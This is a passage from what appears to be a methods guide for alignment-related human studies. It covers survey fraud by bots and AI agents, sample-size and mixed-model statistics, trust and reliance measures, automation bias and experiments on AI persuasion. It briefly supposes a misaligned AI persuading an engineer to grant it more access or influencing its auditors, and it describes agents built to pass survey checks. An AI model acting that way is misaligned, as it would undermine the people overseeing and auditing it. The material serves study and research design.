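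Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The figure was 6% on Prolific, 11% on CloudResearch Connect, 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and in-person testing could be due to chance. Some of these failures probably came from people who pasted text or looked things up.

Prolific funded another study, which Retraction Watch covered in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and that outsiders couldn't test its detector. But Zhang's team also found few failures on Prolific and many on Mechanical Turk, so Prolific looks like a reasonable choice for now.

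One agent passed all the tests it attempted, but its designer knew what they were and could practise on them. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money with it. That cost is less of a deterrent in alignment studies, which often pay $5, and no deterrent in a study that pays experts hundreds of dollars. Teams should vary their tests and keep them secret. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements are worth checking, since in *FP-Agent* (2026) they distinguished seven agents from people more reliably than technical details of the browser did.

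Human fraud may still be a larger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes online networks where people share ways of getting into surveys. A team that recruits lawyers online should first check their credentials and ask them a few legal questions.

### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants to compare debate with consultancy on legal questions. It could hire 400 crowdworkers for 15 minutes each, or 60 trained judges or 30 lawyers for three hours each. The crowdworkers get the $18 an hour and 50-cent bonus that Liu's team paid. Everything else here is an assumption:

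- **Crowdworkers:** 60% earn the bonus, the platform charges a third on top, and 369 people each give one usable verdict.
- **Trained judges:** the team screens 300 candidates for five minutes each at $18 an hour, then pays the 60 it keeps $30 an hour. The platform charges the same fee. Training takes an hour and each verdict ten minutes.
- **Experts:** they earn $100 an hour, and recruiting them adds 20%. Instructions take 20 minutes and each verdict ten.

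| | Crowdworkers | Trained judges | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | 100 | 205 | 90 |
| Payments | $1,920 | $5,850 | $9,000 |
| Fees and recruitment | $640 | $1,950 | $1,800 |
| Total | $2,560 | $7,800 | $10,800 |
| Usable verdicts | 369 | 720 | 480 |
| Cost per verdict | $6.94 | $10.83 | $22.50 |

The experts cost about four times as much as the crowdworkers in total but only about three times as much per verdict, because crowdworkers spend much of their 15 minutes learning the task. But 480 verdicts from 30 people carry less information than one verdict each from 480 people, because one person's verdicts tend to be similar.

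The table leaves out the cost of the answer key. If two lawyers each spend half an hour on each of 40 questions, at $100 an hour, the key adds $4,000 to any of these studies. The crowdworker study then costs $6,560, so using crowdworkers saves a smaller share of the total cost than it seems to.

A team that can't decide could run the main comparison on crowdworkers and have ten experts judge a sample of the same debates, which would add about $3,600. If debate leads by a similar margin in both groups, the team can probably test its next version on crowdworkers alone. If only the experts do better with debate, the crowdworkers may lack the knowledge to follow the arguments, and the team should try trained judges before giving up on the protocol.

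## Setting the sample size and analysing the answers

The crowdworker study in that budget yields 369 verdicts, or about 185 per protocol. If debate really raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, the study would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase. A team can calculate this chance before spending any money.

### How many judges to recruit

A study's *power* is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A result is significant at the 5% level if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect.

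Suppose a team wants to know whether padding an argument helps it win. One group of judges reads an ordinary debate that each side wins half the time. Another reads a version with one side padded, and the team expects that side to win 58.6% of the time, a shift as large as the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues found. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

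The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.586, this gives 7.85 × (0.250 + 0.243) / 0.086², or about 520 people per group.

With 100 per group, the power is only 23%. If the team observed a difference of 8.6 points, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to +22, so padding could have no effect or a large one. Only a difference of about 14 points or more would be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true effect by at least 60%. The study could still rule out very large effects, since finding no difference at all would make a true shift of 20 points implausible.

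Liu and colleagues managed with 369 people because they compared debates where side A's arguments had been rewritten to debates where side B's had. Judges chose side A 66.9% of the time in the first case and 49.7% in the second. This 17.2-point gap is twice the reported effect, and detecting a gap twice as large takes about a quarter as many people, roughly 130 per group.

When the outcome is a score, calculating the sample size requires the score's standard deviation. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, a 2025 experiment, planned for 1,500 people, split across three kinds of label and four policies, to detect a 3-point difference in support on a 100-point scale. That sample is large enough if scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions. Within a single policy, with 125 people per label, the experiment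 could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

The hardest part is choosing the effect size. Published effects tend to be too large. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that effects in social science replications are typically less than half the original size. If the true shift is 4.3 points, the padding study needs about 2,100 people per group. A safer choice is the smallest effect that would change what the team does next. The guidelines also recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims, which raises the original 520 to about 890.

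Carro and colleagues instead planned for a conventional "medium" effect, which required at least 20 people for each combination of protocol and prior belief. A percentage based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points. They ended up with 32 to 77 people in each group, which still leaves a margin of about 11 to 17 points.

### Many verdicts from few judges

One judge's verdicts tend to be similar, so each extra one adds less information. The *design effect* measures the loss:

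design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts per judge, and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same judge. Dividing the total number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts that would provide the same precision.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 judges completed 448 consultancy sessions, or about 6.6 each. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 5.6 × 0.1 = 1.56, and the sessions count as about 287 independent ones. At ρ = 0.3 they would count as only 167, so a team should estimate ρ from a pilot or an earlier study. When the same judges use both protocols, comparing them loses less precision than these figures suggest, because a judge's general ability affects both results.

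Even a small correlation between observations of the same item can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each item has many observations. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, had 8,387 observations on 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within items was only 0.066, but the observations gave no more information than fewer than 900 independent ones would have.

### Questions are a sample too

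Debate studies have the same problem with their items, the debates. If 500 people judge one debate, the team learns a lot about that debate but very little about debate in general. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point in 1973 about language experiments that tested a few words on many people and drew conclusions about words in general.

Suppose a trick shifts verdicts by 8.6 points on average, but the shift varies between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four stories, the average has a standard error of 10/√4 = 5 points even if the team recruits a million judges. Power then can't exceed about 40%. With 40 stories, the standard error due to variation between stories falls to 1.6 points. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) gives general methods for calculating power in such designs and shows that it reaches a ceiling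 when the set of items is fixed.

Liu's speaking-order result illustrates the problem. The paper reports p < .001, as if each judge were a separate test of speaking order. But the order never varied within a story. There are only six ways to choose which two of the four stories go in the truthful-first group, so the two easiest would both end up there one time in six by chance. The main result is safer because the team applied every trick to both sides of every story, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out.

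The usual remedy is a model with separate terms for judges and questions:

log-odds that judge i is right on question j = β₀ + β₁ × debate + uᵢ + wⱼ

Here "debate" is 1 under debate and 0 under consultancy, β₁ is the effect of the protocol, uᵢ is how good the judge is, and wⱼ is how easy the question is. If the protocol may help more on some questions than others, the model needs another term for that. Rahman's team included uᵢ but not wⱼ. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that analyses treating only people or only items as a sample could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Running one analysis by judge and another by question doesn't fully solve the problem, according to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*.

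*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. Forty debates at ten minutes each would take a judge nearly seven hours. Few teams can ask for that much time, although in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) 47 volunteers each rated 620 AI answers over several weeks. A debate study can instead give each judge a few questions from a large set. It should rotate the questions so that some judges see each one under debate and others see it under consultancy.

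Repeating the analysis with each topic left out in turn is a quick way to check whether a result depends on one topic. Carro's debate condition covered ten topics with about nine judges each, and the number of correct judges rose by 15, so two topics could in principle account for the whole gain. A replication should use new questions as well as new people, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends.

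### Comparing answers before and after

When the same people answer twice, the analysis should compare each person with themselves. For right-or-wrong answers the standard method is *McNemar's test*, which ignores everyone whose answer stayed the same. In Carro's debate condition, 19 judges switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time. A test that treated the before and after answers as coming from different people would give about 3%.

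Judges who discuss a case together don't give independent answers, so Carro and colleagues adapted the test for their group discussions. They calculated the net change in correct answers in each chat room, then randomly flipped the signs of these changes many times to see how often chance alone gave a total as large as the one they observed.

### Several tests and one plan

A team that runs 20 independent tests with no real effects has a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The *Holm correction* accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Liu and colleagues tested their four tricks separately, and padding came closest to significance with p = .052, which becomes about .21 when multiplied by four.

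The correction can change a conclusion. In Carro's human discussion groups, 21 people switched to the right answer after reading the debate and 7 switched away from it. Tested alone, this difference gives a p value of about .01, but the corrected value is .118. The size of the correction depends on which tests are grouped together, so researchers should decide the grouping in advance and name one main test.

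Preregistration records such decisions, though plans often change. Liu and colleagues list their changes in an appendix, with reasons. They halved the bonus to save money, reported percentage points instead of odds ratios, and dropped a planned comparison between human and AI judges. The most important change is probably the limit on reading speed. The plan had mentioned comprehension and attention checks without specifying them, and the new limit accounted for 29 of the 31 exclusions. If the released data include those 29 people, anyone can check whether the limit matters by adding them back to the main analysis.

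The plan should also specify when recruitment stops. A team that tests its results after each quarter of the participants and stops as soon as p falls below .05 has a false-positive rate of about 13%.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers often refine prompts after seeing the model's output, which makes it hard to tell a pilot from the real test. For studies with AI, the plan should therefore also specify the model and its settings, the final prompts, and what the researchers will do if the model refuses to answer.

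### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. Each of Liu's four tricks had about 75 judges, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the average size. Even if all four tricks worked, there would be about a 20% chance that none reached significance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who scored higher on a susceptibility questionnaire were easier to persuade in three experiments. The effect was similar in size each time, but it was significant in only one of the experiments and in the pooled data.

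A confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible. Carro and colleagues found that judges were almost equally accurate whether the final question concerned the debated claim or a related one, and suggested that the benefit of debate carries over. Judges were 0.8 points less accurate on the debated claim, but the interval ran from 15.0 points less accurate to 13.3 points more accurate. They may therefore have done as well or better on the related claim, or they may have lost most of debate's 16-point gain there.

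To show that two protocols perform about equally well, a team can run an *equivalence test*. It first chooses the largest difference it would consider unimportant, say 5 percentage points either way, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls inside that range. With accuracy between 50% and 60%, 80% power requires about 1,700 people per group.

### When the model is out of date

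By the time a study is published, the model it used may be hard to obtain. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 uses of a named model in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model had been retired by publication or was due to be retired within two years. Debate studies face the same risk. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4-Turbo, which argued both sides in Khan's experiment, for retirement on 23 October 2026.

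Saving the raw material makes a study much easier to reproduce. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the fifteen models it tested were no longer available within about three months, but the team could still redo most of its analysis from saved outputs. Liu and colleagues released all 68 of their debates, so others can show them to new judges without the original model. Interactive protocols are harder to rerun because the AI's replies depend on what each judge asks. A team should at least publish the transcripts, the prompts and the exact model version. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that eight of the papers it examined didn't name the model.

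None of this shows whether the result holds for newer models. To find out, the team has to test several generations of models in the same experiment, assign judges to them at random, and report how the effect changes from one generation to the next. It helps to include a model with downloadable weights, because the team can keep a copy and reuse it in later studies. If results with that model change, the cause is probably the judges or the procedure.

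Detecting a trend requires a large sample, however. Suppose debate's lead over consultancy is 12 points with the oldest of three models, 9 with the next and 6 with the newest. With 500 people per protocol for each model, or 3,000 in all, the 6-point decline has a margin of error of about 9 points. The team could report that debate helped on average across the three models, but not that its advantage is shrinking.

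## Measuring trust in AI and reliance on it

Most of the studies so far measure whether a judge reaches the right answer. Researchers also want to know whether people trust an AI and whether they act on its advice, two things that predict each other poorly.

### An attitude and a behaviour

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what people intend to do, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

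People also rely on systems they don't trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know* (2026) complained that AI invents things and is bad at mathematics, but they still used it heavily. One student explained that they used it because nobody else was available at 2 a.m.

People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See want trust to match what the system can do. They also want trust to have good *resolution*, meaning that it changes noticeably when the system's ability changes. A person's trust has poor resolution if they trust a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time.

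### What a trust questionnaire measures

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000, before modern AI, for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". Many researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 into one trust score.

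The scale's foundations are weak. According to *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert audit from the HRI Scale Database, the original paper doesn't define trust or report the scale's reliability or validity. Jian's team tested single words and later turned them into statements without explaining how. One statement, "I am familiar with the system", isn't obviously about trust, since people can be familiar with a system they distrust.

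*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the survey skews ratings upwards, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The skew matters most when a team reads a score of 5 out of 7 as "fairly high trust", and less when it compares two groups on the same scale.

Combining the 12 items into a single score is a bigger problem. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Each person saw one system behave well and the other behave badly (the bad chatbot claimed, for instance, that 50 is bigger than 5,000). A statistical model in which all 12 items reflect a single quality fitted the answers poorly. A model in which trust and distrust are separate qualities fitted better, although one of the usual measures of fit was still outside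 the recommended range.

Jian's team found a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, which would make them opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues found −0.70, and part of that correlation comes from pooling ratings of good and bad systems. Their published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of about −0.5 among people who watched the same video.

People with very different attitudes can therefore get the same average across all 12 items. Suppose a newcomer who knows nothing about a chatbot answers 2 to every item. With the distrust items reversed, the newcomer's score is (5 × 6 + 7 × 2) / 12, or 3.7. A regular user who lets the chatbot write poems but checks every reference it gives might average 5 on the trust items and 6.2 on the distrust items, which also gives a score of 3.7. Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the two sets of items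 separately, without reversing any.

They admit that the wording could have produced the second factor, because people sometimes misread negative statements. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two factors and raised the same doubt, but accepted a single score because answers to the 12 items were highly consistent. Reporting two scores is safer, since readers can combine them. The 2025 paper also tested a three-item version for studies that measure trust repeatedly. Its items cover how confident people are in the AI, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. All three are positive statements, so researchers can't use this version to distinguish distrust from unfamiliarity.

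Newer scales add questions about the relationship between a person and an AI. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) has 18 items on cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence and reliability, and 9 on affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond. De Duro, Veltri and Golino (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, cover the same two kinds of trust with six items, which they tested on 1,000 Americans. Affective trust may be the main interest in a study of people who confide in a chatbot, but it is probably a distraction in a study of people who check an AI's code.

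Some finer distinctions between aspects of trust do not appear in the data. An 11-item scale from 2023 drew on theories that separate an AI's benevolence from its integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested that distinction and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two, so its analysis treated them as one.

### Counting what people do

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of 22 reliance studies also took answers both before and after the AI's advice. For numerical estimates, a common measure is the *weight of advice*:

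weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 15/20, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The score is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and small changes can produce extreme scores when the two are close. For example, a person who moves from 58 to 62 after advice of 60 scores 2. Averages can mislead too, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the people adopted the advice and half ignored it.

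When people choose between fixed answers, researchers use simpler counts, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out:

agreement = final answers that match the AI's / all answers

switching rate = answers changed to match the AI's / first answers that differed from the AI's

None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore defined appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. They measure it with two numbers:

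relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 questions with two possible answers. A person follows it on 70 of those 75 and on 20 of the 25 it gets wrong, so they agree with it 90% of the time. The person is right on the 70 questions where they followed good advice and the 5 where they rejected bad advice, so their accuracy is 75%, the same as the AI's alone.

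Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that these percentages mix together: how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and how willing they are to follow advice in general. The measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The person follows 93.3% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so d′ is 1.50 − 0.84, or 0.66. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination. With 0.66, a person shown one right and one wrong piece of advice would pick out the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

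Other people could reach the same accuracy in very different ways:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 75 of 75 | 25 of 25 | 100% | 75% | None |
| Person in the example | 70 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 90% | 75% | 0.66 |
| Sceptic | 60 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 70% | 75% | 1.09 |

The sceptic is much better at spotting bad advice but rejects too much good advice. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the sceptic could reach about 79% accuracy by following the AI more readily. The person in the example could hardly improve that way, because with a d′ of 0.66 and an AI that is right 75% of the time, the best possible policy gives 75.5%. Telling this person to be more or less careful is therefore close to useless. They need help recognising errors, such as evidence they can check.

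A single person's d′ is imprecise. Because the example includes only 25 wrong answers, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1.4. Researchers should include plenty of wrong advice, pool many participants, or both.

Recording the person's answers before they see the AI's advice gives more information. Suppose the person was first right on 45 of the 75 questions where the AI was right, and on 15 of the 25 where it was wrong. After right advice they corrected 25 of their 30 mistakes, for a relative AI reliance of 83%. After wrong advice they kept 5 of their 15 right answers, for a relative self-reliance of 33%. Their first answer already matched the AI's on 55 questions, so most of the 90% agreement isn't evidence that the advice influenced them.

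### Whether trusting people rely more

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and use of it. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators perform four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their ratings on Jian's scale predicted how much they used the automation, though the type of task and the workload did. But with 17 people, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

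Trust appears to be a much stronger predictor when researchers ask about intentions. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated intention to use a system. However, an intention item such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" closely resembles a trust item, and participants answered both about a written scenario in which they had nothing at stake.

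Noisy measurement also explains some of the weak correlations with behaviour. If trust and reliance really correlate at 0.5, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.94, and a measure of reliance based on a few decisions has a reliability of 0.4, the expected correlation is 0.5 × √(0.94 × 0.4), or about 0.31. Timing may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures people's trust in the AI after each decision and compares the rating with whether they switch answers on the next one, which is a fairer test than one questionnaire at the end.

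### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also be wrong about whether an AI helped them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

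METR reported a follow-up with newer tools in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers said they had kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI.

The first trial's finding that AI slowed people down is therefore out of date, but the gap between what participants believed and what was measured is still a good reason not to accept users' estimates of time saved. The follow-up shows that timed trials can fail too, because some people had come to rely on AI so much that they avoided the control condition.

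### People and AI together

In the example above, the person with AI help did no better than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) report a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI usually beat people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

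The average combines cases with different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to lower performance. Scalable oversight concerns the second case. Most of these experiments used older systems and only showed people advice, so they don't test protocols such as debate. They do suggest that giving a human the final decision doesn't necessarily add safety.

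One possible cause is automation bias. To measure it, a researcher needs to know how often people would have been wrong without the AI. In the example, the AI got 25 questions wrong. The person got 10 of these wrong before seeing its advice and 20 wrong after, so only the extra 10 mistakes can be due to the advice.

A review of clinical decision-support systems by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported a far larger effect among 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions because they also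 include the help that right ones gave.

Deference can also survive an effort to check, as when Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after researching them online.

### Judges who override risk scores

Courts provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Many American judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed how judges respond and found that they often override the scores and show little sign of over-relying on them. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them. In Virginia, such scores influenced sentencing less over time.

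These results are weaker evidence against automation bias than they seem. The 70% includes cases where the judge would have made the same decision anyway, and an unchanged average could hide good and bad influences that cancel out. Many of the scores also come from simple formulas based on facts such as age and criminal record, and a judge may find it easier to dismiss a number than a fluent explanation from a language model.

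Overriding isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Pretrial risk tools typically have an AUC between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend or miss court higher than a randomly chosen one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which the review describes, some judges beat the algorithm. They were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. A count of overrides can't distinguish these groups. Researchers also need to know how the overridden cases turned out, which is difficult when nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

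### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on the decision that the result will inform:

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to give people the AI | Accuracy of people alone, the AI alone and both together |
| Whether a person can act as a safety check | Share of wrong advice rejected, and d′ |
| Which explanation or interface to use | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance |
| How much an AI forecast moves human estimates | Weight of advice, with its distribution |
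| Whether the AI saves time | Timed tasks with random assignment |
| Why people avoid or misuse the AI | Separate trust and distrust scores, plus interviews |

When human supervision serves as a safety check, the team should decide before the study what share of errors supervisors must catch, then test them on the kinds of errors the team worries about. A trust score can't replace this test, even if it is low, because a wary supervisor may still approve everything when the queue is long.

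Questionnaires are still worth including because the same behaviour can have different causes. Two employees who accept every suggestion look identical in a log, but one may believe the AI and the other may have no time to disagree. Better error displays might help the first, while the second needs a lighter workload. Questionnaires can also show how people reach a decision. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 crowdworkers assess an AI's fact-checking verdicts. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the underlying evidence. If the AI's explanations become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the people who rely on them are probably at greater risk, even if both groups have made the same decisions until then.

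## Measuring how far AI changes people's minds

Alignment researchers measure persuasion for two reasons. An AI that could talk people into almost anything would be dangerous, because a government or a fraudster could use it, or it could talk an engineer into giving it more access. Persuasion can also make human feedback less reliable, because training rewards a model for convincing its raters even when it is wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about misaligned AI influencing the people who audit it.

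### The basic experiment

In most studies, people rate a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), discuss it with an AI for about ten minutes, and rate it again. A control group rates the statement twice without hearing any argument about it.

effect = mean final rating in the AI group − mean final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 40 and the AI argues for the statement. If the AI group ends at 52 and the control group at 42, the effect is 10 percentage points rather than 12, because the control group moved 2 points without the AI. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

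If everyone moves from 30 to 40, the effect is 10 points but they all still disagree, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Some studies instead report the relative change, which is 20% for a belief that falls 16 points from 80 to 64.

In the 2026 experiments, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so the novelty of talking to an AI couldn't explain the effect. A static message is another useful comparison. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some people a 200-word persuasive text to read. Conversation was 2.9 points more persuasive than the text with one model and 3.6 points with another (41% and 52% more). These figures imply that the text alone moved people by about 7 points, so roughly two thirds of the effect didn't require a conversation.

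### Demand effects and dropout

A *demand effect* occurs when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and change their answers to match. Someone who spends ten minutes arguing with a chatbot and then sees the same question again can easily guess the purpose. A control group doesn't remove this problem, because its members didn't argue with a chatbot. If 30% of participants shift their answers by 10 points out of politeness, a true average effect of 7 points will look like 10. Comparing two persuaders is safer, since politeness probably inflates both effects.

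One remedy is to ask again much later. When Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed people five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). They argue that a wish to please researchers could hardly last that long. This is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points reflect real changes of opinion, but the follow-up doesn't show whether the 11 points that disappeared were real changes that faded or just politeness.

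Another remedy is to measure behaviour that costs something. In the last of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

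Researchers need to measure behaviour separately because opinions may not predict it. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), showed that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. How much an AI changes people's attitudes may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can get them to sign a petition.

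Dropout biases the result if persuasion itself makes people leave. Suppose 4% of the AI group quit in irritation without changing their minds, and the rest show an average effect of 10 points. The true average is 9.6 points, so dropout this low barely changes the estimate. In the 2025 experiments, 2–4% of people left after the conversation started, and the results held when the analysts assumed that none of them had changed their minds.

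When more people drop out of one group than another, analysts can use *Lee bounds*. Suppose 97% of people finish after talking to an AI but only 94% after talking to a human. The analyst removes the most persuaded 3% from the AI group. If the AI is still more persuasive, selective dropout probably can't explain its lead. In the 2026 experiments, the AI was still more persuasive after this adjustment.

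Far more people drop out before follow-up surveys. About 69% of participants in the 2026 attitude experiments answered the later survey. If the AI's effect had vanished in those who didn't answer, the average effect would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9.

### Tailoring the argument to the person

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) drew more attention to AI persuasion than any other experiment. Costello's team suspected that nobody had offered believers good enough evidence about their particular theory, whereas many psychologists thought that conspiracy beliefs resisted evidence because they met emotional needs. GPT-4 Turbo argued with participants about a conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

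In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper over a data error. The researchers had found the error themselves, according to Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), a Chinese news report. Their corrected data archive, from September 2026, has 2,044 people in the main analyses and again shows a reduction of about 20%.

Related experiments found similar effects. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that they were wrong did. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* also reports a lasting reduction. But members of the original team worked on both studies, so neither is an independent replication.

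In these experiments, the AI responded to the person's own reasons. An AI can also tailor its arguments to facts about the person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents the participant's age, education, politics and similar details. With these details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of bringing the participant closer to its side (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without them, its advantage over human opponents wasn't statistically significant.

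This doesn't show that the personal details made the difference, because that depends on how GPT-4 performs with and without them. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger sample, and personalisation added only 0.4 points.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

Those experiments tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see which changes mattered:

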